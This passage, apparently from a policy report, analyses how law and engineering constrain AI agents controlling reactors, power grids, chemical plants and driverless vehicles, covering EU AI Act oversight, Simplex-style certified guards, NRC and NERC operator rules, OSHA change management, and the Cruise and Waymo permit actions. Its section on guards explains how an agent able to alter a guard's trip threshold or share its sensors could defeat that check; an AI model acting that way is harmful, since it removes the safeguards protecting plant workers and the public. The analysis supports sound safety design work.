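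The Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which lets Parliament or the Council block the Commission's text within two months, or four if they extend the period. Until the machinery rules have their own standards for high-risk AI, a product that follows the standards under the AI Act is presumed to comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the maker should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

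Trade unions object that the Omnibus has replaced clear requirements with a promise of future ones, and that standards cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

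Ståhl and Romani are right about the uncertainty but overstate the gap. The new deadline for the machinery rules is the day the AI Act's own requirements will start for other products, so machinery will fall behind only if the Commission is late or its text is weak. If the forklift's detector counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require an outside assessment and records of its safety decisions from January 2027. If it does not, their case is stronger, because the specific protection for learned components would have to wait for the Commission.

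Other equipment stays under the AI Act. The reactor's pressure vessel comes under the EU's rules on pressure equipment, which remain in Section A, so a learned component that protects the vessel would have to meet the Act's requirements from 2 August 2028. Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity are on a separate list, Annex III, and would have to meet the requirements from 2 December 2027. In a single chemical plant, the machinery rules could therefore cover a learned component that stops the motor-driven stirrer, while the AI Act covers another that protects the vessel.

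Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the AI Act's requirements until their design changes significantly. A supplier that updates its model every few months could soon lose this exemption, which is another reason to freeze a version.

The supplier must also determine whether its agent is a safety component. Under the new definition in the European Union's amendment, a component fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An AI system used only for non-safety aspects of performance, convenience or automation does not qualify. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies, regardless of how the supplier describes it. An agent sold to protect reactors from cooling faults meets the definition by its purpose alone. One sold to increase output might also meet it, because a wrong setpoint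 can overheat a reactor.

A supplier can try to avoid certification by arguing that a failure of the agent endangers nobody, either because an operator approves each proposal or because separate equipment would stop a dangerous one. The first argument gives suppliers another reason to sell agents as advisory, but it is weaker because it relies on the operator to notice a dangerous proposal.

### What human oversight requires

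If an agent is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act applies, which the Omnibus did not change. The article requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice odd behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The oversight measures should match the risk, the setting and the degree of autonomy.

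None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act states that requirement explicitly where it applies, as with remote biometric identification, for which two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that adjusted a reactor's feed within an operating envelope could comply if a trained operator could follow what it was doing and stop it. This standard is close to Anthropic's current policy for hardware and looser than OpenAI's.

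A supplier may still choose to have an operator approve each action because this is easy to demonstrate. An inspector can see a confirmation button, but it takes more work to show that one operator can effectively oversee an agent that changes a setpoint every few seconds. However, a button alone would not satisfy Article 14 if the operator lacked the time or information to disagree with the agent.

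### A simple guard around the agent

Because certifying the agent is so hard, engineers usually let it control the process uncertified and add a simple certified guard that can overrule it. This is called runtime assurance. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design, Simplex, in the 1990s so that engineers could try out complicated control software without trusting it.

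A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch. The switch monitors the equipment and transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the equipment safe. For the reactor, the agent would be the complex controller, and the simple one could just close the feed valve and fully open the coolant valve.

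The hard part is deciding when it is too late. Suppose the reactor is safe up to 120°C, the temperature can rise by at most 2°C a minute, the guard checks it every 10 seconds and the feed valve takes 30 seconds to close. In those 40 seconds the temperature can rise by 1.3°C. The material already in the tank will go on reacting after the feed stops and can add another 8°C. The guard therefore has to act by

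120 − 1.3 − 8 = 110.7°C

which is why a careful engineer might set the trip at 110°C.

Under this arrangement the certificate covers the guard, so the supplier can replace the agent's model without starting the 3,400 years again. The plant should still review the change, but the certifier doesn't have to decide whether the new model is the one it approved.

Foster (2026), in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, recommends much the same division for industry. He would keep AI out of certified control loops, give it fixed ranges and rate limits that it cannot override, and leave the interlocks to conventional controllers. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for what this costs.

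Part of the cost is buying and testing separate sensors, logic and a valve for the guard. The safety margin can cost more. If the reaction gives its best yield at 112°C but the limit is set lower to allow for the worst case, the plant loses some product every day. Each unnecessary shutdown also wastes material, and restarting a reactor has its own hazards.

The agent's quality still matters, because the trip's SIL depends on how often the reactor needs it. The earlier calculation gave the trip SIL 2 on the assumption that the reactor would need it at most once a year. If a poor agent pushes the temperature to the limit every week, a broken trip will probably be needed within days, long before the yearly test can find the fault. The accident rate at this barrier then approaches the trip's own failure rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the same equipment reaches only SIL 1 in the table's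 hourly column.

Earlier factory software was safe largely because its designers fixed in advance every message and choice available to it. Zhang argues that this solution does not transfer to agents that make up new ways of working as they go. He is right about the agent's reasoning, which nobody can list in advance. But the agent's plan, however inventive, acts on the reactor through a few valves and setpoints, and the guard only has to check what happens there.

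A guard can protect only against hazards that its designers understood. Suppose an agent lets the reactor run slightly too cool while it keeps feeding in raw material. The reaction slows down and unreacted material builds up in the tank. A guard that checks only for high temperature will not step in. When the tank warms up again, all of that material can react at once and raise the temperature by far more than the 8°C allowed for in the calculation. An engineer who knows this hazard can add a limit on feed at low temperature, but nobody at T2 could have done the same for the second reaction.

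The guard must also be independent of the agent. If the agent can change the guard's trip threshold, or if both rely on the same faulty thermometer, a single failure can make both fail. Giving the guard its own thermometer and blocking commands from the agent's network removes most of this risk, but also makes the guard less convenient for staff to adjust.

Finally, the guard needs a safe state to go to. A reactor usually has one, since the plant can stop the feed and cool the tank. Some plants that already let learned controllers act alone rely on this kind of fallback. A car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot simply stop, so its makers have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole driving system is safe. A power grid is even harder to protect this way, because cutting off a region may save the equipment but leaves hospitals and homes without electricity.

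## Who may operate a plant or a power grid

Some laws allow only qualified people to operate the controls, however good the safety equipment is. A company that runs an American nuclear plant could break its licence by letting an agent change the reactor's power, even with a certified guard around the agent. A similar but looser rule applies to grid control rooms. Federal law does not license the operators of chemical plants, but it affects the use of agents there by requiring plants to review most changes before making them.

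### Licensed operators in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the company that runs a reactor and the people who operate its controls. Under Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, the company may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls. The main exception is for supervised trainees. A licensed person must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and a site with a single running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift.

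Controls are the devices that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, are one example. Other equipment can change the power indirectly. In most American reactors, cooler water entering the core speeds up the reaction, so shutting off a heater on the water supply can raise the power. Section 50.54 also requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls for these indirect changes.

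An agent in such a plant can read the instruments, diagnose a fault and recommend lower power, but a licensed operator has to move the rods. If the agent ran the water heaters, it would need the operator's consent. An operator could perhaps consent in advance to a range of settings, like an operating envelope, but the section does not mention advance consent.

A lawyer might argue that the ban doesn't cover software, because software isn't "anyone". Automatic shutdown systems can already legally insert control rods without an operator's approval, but the NRC is stricter about automation that adjusts output. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) states that section 50.54 does not permit load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. The NRC would probably raise the same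 objection to an agent that chose the power level by itself.

In an emergency, senior operators can also approve a departure from a plant's licence conditions if members of the public need immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously protect them as well. The plant must have this approval before it departs from the conditions. This authority would be very hard to write into an agent's limits. An agent might be the first to suggest a departure, but the senior operator would have to decide that the rules no longer fit the situation.

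### Reactors that stay safe without an operator

Since 29 April 2026, companies have been able to choose a newer set of rules, Part 53, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The rules create a class of plant whose safety does not depend on anything an operator does.

To qualify for this class under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on human action, and a risk assessment must confirm this for the accidents it analyses. The safety features must not need manual operation when equipment fails, and no credible human error may disable them. A reactor might qualify if its reaction slows as it heats up and it loses heat to the surrounding air without pumps.

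People at these plants still need a licence, but it is much easier to get. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* describes a general licence that covers anyone whose job may involve the controls and who follows the licence's conditions. According to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, the employer trains and examines these operators and reports their names to the NRC each year, and the operators must be able to shut the reactor down.

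Part 53 also loosens two rules that matter to an agent. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, operating equipment that affects power indirectly no longer requires an operator's consent, as long as a licensed person is monitoring the plant. An agent could therefore keep adjusting the water heaters while an operator watched, which is close to how an operating envelope works.

The other change is that Part 53 allows load following, as long as a licensed person, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious settings can immediately block a demand that would threaten safe operation. Oddly, this might give an agent working for the grid more influence over the reactor than an agent inside the plant. The grid's agent could ask for 5 per cent more power, and the reactor's automatic controls could supply it without anyone approving the request. The plant's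 own agent still could not manipulate the controls on its own initiative, because Part 53 also reserves them for licensed people.

In May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors. Part 57 would include a similar class of "operator-independent" plants, and the NRC expects some of them to go very long periods without anyone needing to touch the controls. The law firm Pillsbury describes the proposal as supporting autonomous operations. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, so the agency had not decided how much of either to allow.

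A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version. The NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under that order, on reusing government test data, only in late October (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

The NRC cannot drop operator licences altogether because, as its Part 57 proposal explains, the Atomic Energy Act requires it to license any individual who manipulates a reactor's controls. The Act doesn't quite require that a person manipulate them, though, so it may allow software to run a reactor. Separately, the NRC argues for keeping someone with authority even at a plant that doesn't need an operator, because it cannot predict every situation the plant might face.

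A plant qualifies because its physics and equipment keep it safe whatever the operator does, so qualifying does not depend on trusting the software. But the rules refer to credible human errors, and an agent's errors may be different. For example, a person is unlikely to send 400 slightly wrong commands in a minute. A company that wanted an agent at the controls would have to show that the plant's safety features could withstand errors like that too.

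### Certified operators in grid control rooms

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Its standard on operators' credentials, PER-003, requires the organisations that coordinate the grid and balance its supply and demand to staff their real-time control desks with system operators who hold a NERC certificate. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an AI agent cannot hold one of these posts.

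The certificate comes with authority over other companies. Under NERC's transmission operations standard, TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by giving operating instructions. A power station must comply with these instructions unless it physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from the personnel responsible for running the grid in real time, which excludes discussion of possible options. An advisory agent can therefore suggest that a power station raise its output by 200 megawatts, but the station has no duty to do so until a system operator issues it as a command.

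Much of grid control, however, is automatic. Software adjusts the output of many generators every few seconds, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. The operators' judgement is needed more for actions with serious consequences, above all cutting off customers to protect the rest of the grid.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how hard it can be to decide whether to approve an agent's recommendation. The alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed, and the utility's operators did not realise for more than an hour that they were losing power lines. American and Canadian investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout, which affected some 50 million people. An agent with its own source of data might have recommended that cut. To follow the recommendation, the operators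 would have had to black out hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses while their own screens showed nothing wrong.

Grid companies have so far described machine learning mainly as an aid to operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes it as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster. Faster decisions are useful only if operators can check the recommendations, which the Ohio operators would have had no way to do.

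### Management of change in chemical plants

The operators of an American chemical plant need no federal licence, and their employer decides who is competent. But a plant that holds more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals must follow the process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119. The standard requires a management-of-change review before the plant alters its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, unless the change is a "replacement in kind", meaning a new part that meets the old one's design specification.

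Suppose the plant wants to let its agent vary the feed between 80 and 100 per cent of normal, the operating envelope from the earlier example. The plant's engineers first set out the technical basis for the change. They might explain that the agent reacts to fouling earlier than operators do, and attach the simulator results. They then assess how the change would affect safety and health, including what would happen if the agent misread a sensor or lost its connection halfway through a command.

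They then work out which operating procedures have to change, and must write down who watches the agent, how to switch it off and what the operator does afterwards. The review must also state how long the change will last, because a three-month trial that nobody remembers to end can become permanent without a proper assessment. They must also decide who has to authorise the change.

After authorisation, the plant must inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects before it can switch the agent on. It must also correct any safety documents that are now out of date, and a change big enough to alter the safety information requires a safety review before start-up. The whole process can easily take weeks.

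It would be absurd to repeat this for every new setpoint, and OSHA does not expect it. A non-mandatory appendix to the standard explains that operators need the flexibility to run the process within its established limits, and that only operation outside those limits requires the review. For the feed, there are therefore two sets of limits. If the plant's procedures allow anything from 50 to 105 per cent of normal, the possibilities are:

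| Proposed feed | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent | The agent, within its operating envelope |
| 60 per cent | The operator, because it is an exception for the agent but normal for the plant |
| 45 per cent | Nobody on the spot, until the plant has completed a management-of-change review |

Under the last row, the agent and the operator may not agree between themselves to run the plant in a way that nobody has assessed. An operator may still shut down the reactor in an emergency, because the standard requires the plant to have emergency shutdown procedures ready. Widening the agent's envelope from 80 to 70 per cent would also need a review because it alters the control logic, even though an operator may already choose 70.

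A new model version is harder to classify. OSHA's appendix lists revisions to computer programs among the changes that need managing, and that seems to cover a new model. The supplier might argue that the update is a replacement in kind. That argument works for a pump, because anyone can check a new pump against the specified flow, pressure and materials. A language model has no comparable specification. A library of past faults could serve as one, but a new model could pass tests on all of them and still behave differently from the old model on the next fault.

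It is safer to treat each new version as a change and to base the depth of the review on what the agent can do. If the agent only advises, the plant might run the test library, tell the operators what is different and have one authorised person sign. If the agent can move the setpoint, a fuller hazard review makes sense. In both cases, the plant needs advance notice of the update.

OSHA largely lets the employer choose who signs off on a change. Its appendix suggests that a checklist and one authorised person may be enough for a minor change that everyone understands, while a complex one may need approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. An agent could draft most of the paperwork, probably quite well. But if it also writes the technical basis for its own upgrade, the people who sign should get their evidence from another source.

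### The advice of nine cyber and security agencies

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, is joint advice from nine cyber and security agencies in seven countries. It advises the owners and operators of critical infrastructure on machine learning, language models and AI agents that work with operational technology (OT).

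The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that it can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false answers.

The agencies do not define a safety decision. They use "safety" only for functional safety, so the sentence clearly covers an agent that decides whether to trip a reactor. It probably doesn't cover one that raises the feed slightly to improve the yield. An agent that cuts the feed because the cooling is failing falls between the two. Making that agent advisory only partly addresses the agencies' concern. A person then makes the decision, but the agencies also warn that a hallucination can give operators false information.

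Their advice on control in general is less strict. They tell owners to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, rather than prohibit it. The NSA (2025), one of the nine, summarises this advice as including a human in critical decisions, which does not rule out letting an agent make routine ones.

The agencies distinguish between passive and active systems. A passive system might study vibration data and recommend replacing a pump, and the plant can send that recommendation through its existing change process. An active system directly influences control, and the agencies urge caution with these systems because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. If AI is updating the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person should step in.

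This distinction doesn't quite fit the reactor. A recommendation to cut the feed during a cooling failure comes from a passive system, but the operator cannot wait weeks for a change review before acting on it. The plant has to decide in advance which recommendations an operator may accept on the spot, and its documented operating limits are the natural basis for that decision.

Some of the technical advice would limit an agent to making recommendations, whatever its owner intended. CISA and the other agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI has no standing access to the OT network, so an agent would have no route to the feed controller. The agencies also want owners to be able to bypass the AI and return to ordinary automation or manual control, and to record the AI's actions under a separate identity. Without one, investigators might find a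 fatal setpoint in the log and be unable to tell whether the operator or the agent had entered it.

All of this is guidance rather than law, and the document carries a disclaimer that following it is voluntary. It may still matter in court, because an injured neighbour's lawyer could ask why the plant ignored the published advice of nine government agencies. A plant that departs from the guidance would be wise to record its reasons, for instance in the management-of-change file.

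The guidance is also a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since then. This weakens the agencies' argument about reliability, at least for ordinary faults. It does less to address their concern about speed, because a better agent may act faster and leave the operator even less time to notice a rare mistake.

### Britain's different starting point

British law gives the company more say than US law does over who may operate a nuclear plant. The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses nuclear sites but, unlike the NRC, does not license individual control-room operators. Under condition 12 of the standard site licence, the company must make sure that only suitably qualified and experienced people do work that may affect safety, and must appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise certain operations. The regulator checks whether the company's arrangements are adequate.

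For industry in general, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty applies equally to a chemical plant that uses an agent, and no special rule requires a person to approve each of the agent's actions. HSE, which enforces the Act at such plants, expects companies to assess and control the risks of AI that affects health and safety. If HSE prosecutes after an accident, the company has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

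A company could therefore let an agent control the feed at a British plant if it had good evidence that this was safe. It could do the same at an American chemical plant through management of change, but at an existing American nuclear plant the NRC would need to change its rules or grant an exemption. The British approach is more flexible but gives the company less certainty, because the company can't point to a licensed operator or a completed form as proof that it did enough.

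The "reasonably practicable" test could also eventually work against human approval. If evidence showed that an agent acting alone within fixed limits prevented more accidents than one that waited for an operator, a company that kept the confirmation button might have to explain why removing it was not reasonably practicable. No regulator seems close to making that argument, though an agent would not have to perform especially well to beat HSE's own planning figure for operators.

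## Vehicles: approving the driver instead of each manoeuvre

Governments license drivers rather than approving each turn they make. An examiner watches a learner for perhaps forty minutes, and the new driver may then use the licence for decades. Several countries now give driverless vehicles similar permission. Road traffic has become the main field in which AI moves heavy and dangerous equipment in public without a person confirming each action.

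Approving each manoeuvre would be slow and expensive. If a remote employee took five seconds to approve a lane change, a car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel 140 metres in the meantime. A chemical plant already employs operators, so asking them to confirm a setpoint adds little to the wage bill, but a taxi company that paid someone to approve every manoeuvre would save nothing by removing the driver.

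In exchange, the authorities examine the vehicle and often the roads it will use. They require the vehicle to stop safely when it cannot handle a situation. They also collect data on its performance and can withdraw the permission.

### Who counts as the driver

With driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, the human remains the driver and has to watch the road throughout.

German law also has an intermediate arrangement. Sections 1a and 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) let a driver look away from the traffic while an automated system drives. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer hold. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver, even with both hands off the wheel.

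Sections 1d to 1f, which parliament added in 2021, cover vehicles that need no driver at all.

| | Driver assistance | Automation with handover | Driverless operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, all the time | The system, with a driver ready to take over | The system |
| What happens when the system cannot cope | The driver corrects it | It warns the driver, who takes over | It stops safely, and a remote person may help |
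| Who is the driver in German law | The person at the wheel | The person who switched the system on | Nobody |

### The German release rule

A driverless vehicle in Germany needs several approvals before it carries anyone. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit after the manufacturer has made a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. A separate authority, usually that of the federal state, approves the operating area, a defined set of public roads. The vehicle also needs ordinary registration. Inside its area it must be able to drive without anyone steering or constantly watching, so the area works much like an operating envelope.

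The vehicle must also be able to put itself into what the Act calls a minimal-risk state, in which it stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights. It must do this when it reaches the edge of its area or the limits of its abilities, when a fault affects its driving, when it loses the radio link to its supervisor, when someone switches the driving system off, or when it could continue only by breaking traffic law.

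Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street, and a vehicle can only get round it by crossing a solid white line. A human driver would probably look and then cross, but a driverless vehicle has to stop first. It then proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line at walking pace, and sends data about the scene to its technical supervisor, a natural person who may be many kilometres away. The supervisor must assess the proposal and release it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The vehicle then carries out the manoeuvre by itself. If the pictures are too poor to judge, the supervisor has no duty to release the manoeuvre, and the vehicle stays where it is.

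This is final approval in the same sense as in a reactor control room, but the law reserves it for exceptions. The vehicle also makes itself safe before requesting approval, so the supervisor can usually take another minute to think, whereas the reactor agent requests approval while the temperature is still rising.

The vehicle also has to check the supervisor's instructions. When the vehicle can't resolve some other problem, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of waiting for a proposal. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and return to its safe stop. An interlock similarly blocks an operator's command, but it tests a fixed condition, while the vehicle has to assess the street around it. A mistake by either the supervisor or the software should therefore not be enough to cause a crash, provided that they don't both rely on the same misleading camera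 picture.

Sections 1d to 1f do not specify whether the supervisor's release makes it lawful to cross the line, but they do make it easy to find out who released what. The vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it) must store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the software version and any commands sent from outside. The authorities may also ask for the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. Someone with a claim after a crash can demand the relevant data from the keeper, which is much simpler than asking a court to order a chemical company to disclose its logs.

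### Who pays after a crash

Suppose a driverless shuttle in Germany hits a cyclist, whose losses come to €1 million. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable without proof that anyone was careless. This rule is much older than automated driving and also applies to ordinary cars. The keeper avoids liability only if the crash was caused by force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have prevented.

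In practice the keeper's insurer pays. Section 12 limits the keeper's strict liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one event when an automated system was driving, twice the limit for an ordinary car. If the driving system was defective, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the technical supervisor carelessly released a bad manoeuvre, the cyclist can also sue the supervisor, but German insurance law requires the keeper's policy to cover the supervisor.

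Britain reaches a similar result through the insurer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible. A user injured in the vehicle can generally claim compensation from the insurer too.

California has no such scheme. An injured cyclist must bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product, and the company must hold at least $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. But with nobody at the wheel, the company can't blame a driver the way Tesla could. The cyclist also doesn't need to work out which of several suppliers made the mistake when one company both designs the driving system and runs the taxi service, as Waymo does in San Francisco.

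German and British victims can therefore expect payment before anyone has settled whether the software was at fault. Giving victims somebody to sue is no longer a practical reason to keep a person in charge of each manoeuvre.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States supported them. The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

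To show this, a manufacturer needs, among other things, a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and handling software changes. Auditors examine these procedures, which must cover the whole life of the driving system, so a company that tested well before launch and then disbanded its safety team would fail.

The manufacturer must also use a safety case to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. One claim in the case might be that the vehicle never enters a closed lane. The evidence could be a simulation of several thousand cone layouts, a few hundred runs on a test track and a record of real roadworks. Simulation costs little but can make a system look safer than it is, so the regulations set credibility criteria for virtual testing tools. For example, a simulator that always places cones neatly would be poor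 evidence of how the vehicle handles a real closure where the crew placed them unevenly.

After the vehicle enters service, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its performance, and every vehicle must record safety-relevant data. A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody foresaw. In-service reporting is meant to find the others early, when they may cause a near miss rather than a death.

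A competent driver isn't drunk, asleep or texting, so the competent-driver standard is stricter than the average of all human driving, which includes people who are. Crash statistics can show that a fleet is safer than that average, but the approving authorities will have to judge whether it matches a competent driver in a particular situation.

In countries that approve vehicles under the UN's 1958 agreement, including Britain, Japan and the EU members, the rules may take effect around January 2027. The agreement gives governments six months from formal notification to object to a new regulation, and the UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping passed in June 2020 and took effect in January 2021. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, which is almost certainly too early for these countries. Once the rules are in force, each country can still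 decide where and under what conditions driverless vehicles may operate.

The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. They work under a separate 1998 agreement. A country that votes for a global regulation under it must start considering that regulation for its own law but need not adopt it. American manufacturers also certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval, so a driverless taxi in Phoenix will not need a UN certificate.

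The forum amended roughly 90 older regulations at the same meeting so that they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### Britain's transfer of responsibility

The German Act covers what the vehicle must do in some detail, while Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses more on who is responsible for it. Before a vehicle may drive itself on British roads, the government must authorise it and a company must accept the role of authorised self-driving entity. That company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

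Some authorised vehicles will have a user-in-charge, a person who sits in the driving seat and can take control. While the vehicle drives itself, this person is not guilty of offences arising from how it drives. If it runs a red light, the government can impose measures on the company ranging from fines to withdrawing the authorisation. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the vehicle asks the user to take over with enough notice and the user doesn't respond, the protection ends.

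Other vehicles will have no such person, and a licensed operator must oversee their journeys and deal with breakdowns and other incidents.

Unusually, the Act's definition of self-driving excludes human supervision. A vehicle does not travel autonomously if an individual is controlling it, or monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore cannot get a vehicle authorised as self-driving and still rely on an alert user to intervene. In a chemical plant, by contrast, a supplier has an incentive to keep an operator in the loop, because it can often avoid stricter rules that way.

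In return for this transfer, the company must give the regulator accurate and complete safety information. Failing to do so is a crime, with a more serious offence if somebody dies or is badly hurt, and individuals at the company can also be prosecuted. The Act also lets the government restrict the terms companies use to market vehicles that are not authorised. This power addresses problems like the complaint about the name Autopilot in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

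Most of this still depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

### How Cruise lost its permits

A driving licence is useful as a safeguard partly because the state can suspend it. California has done this to companies several times.

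On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The first impact may have been very hard to avoid, but the safe stop caused the dragging. Getting out of traffic is sensible after a minor bump and terrible when a person is trapped underneath, and the system could not distinguish the two situations. A vehicle has to recognise the conditions under which its safe state is actually safe.

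On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing. The DMV's reasons included that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not showing it the part of the video in which the taxi pulled over. Cruise disputed the claim about the video. Within days it stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

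The DMV had taken a milder step two months earlier, in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated a collision between one of the company's taxis and a fire engine. According to a paper by the California State Assembly, the DMV also gave another developer, Pony.ai, its permit back after a vehicle had hit a road barrier, but required a safety driver in the car again.

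### California's order against Waymo

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless services in 15 American metropolitan areas. It began taking passengers onto California's freeways in November 2025, but a year later the state ordered it to stop using them.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two incidents that led to the order. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo vehicles drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo vehicle tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the vehicle to slow it down.

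The DMV changed Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. It bars driverless Waymo vehicles from every freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the order covers both the deployment permit, under which the company carries passengers, and the permit for driverless testing.

The legal ground was that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* pointed to repeated incursions into zones where construction crews and equipment are present. These had continued despite restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on 18 May, when Waymo had also paused freeway rides. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and told the federal regulator about more than a dozen incursions into closed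 work zones. It began restoring freeway rides in late July.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and there was no collision in the Route 101 incident, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also called the episodes largely isolated, which is hard to accept after the June recall. Waymo went further than the order required by also pausing driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continue everywhere, and the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

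The restriction stays until Waymo shows that its vehicles can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not said when it will complete that review.

According to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse. These figures raise the question of how such a fleet could be an imminent hazard.

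A taxi could drive dangerously in construction zones and still have an excellent record over all those miles, because the zones make up a tiny share of its driving. The people at risk there are also different, since road crews working behind cones depend on every vehicle staying out. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly. Waymo's vehicles share software, so they can repeat an error, and three of them entered the same closure, a small-scale example of the repeated error that insurers fear from AI.

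The figures are also weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/r rule used earlier for safety functions, a fleet would have to drive about

3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles

without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower than that. Waymo has only just driven that far, with several versions of its software and mostly on city streets, whose risks differ from those of freeways. Crashes with injuries are far more common, so the company can measure a reduction in them much sooner.

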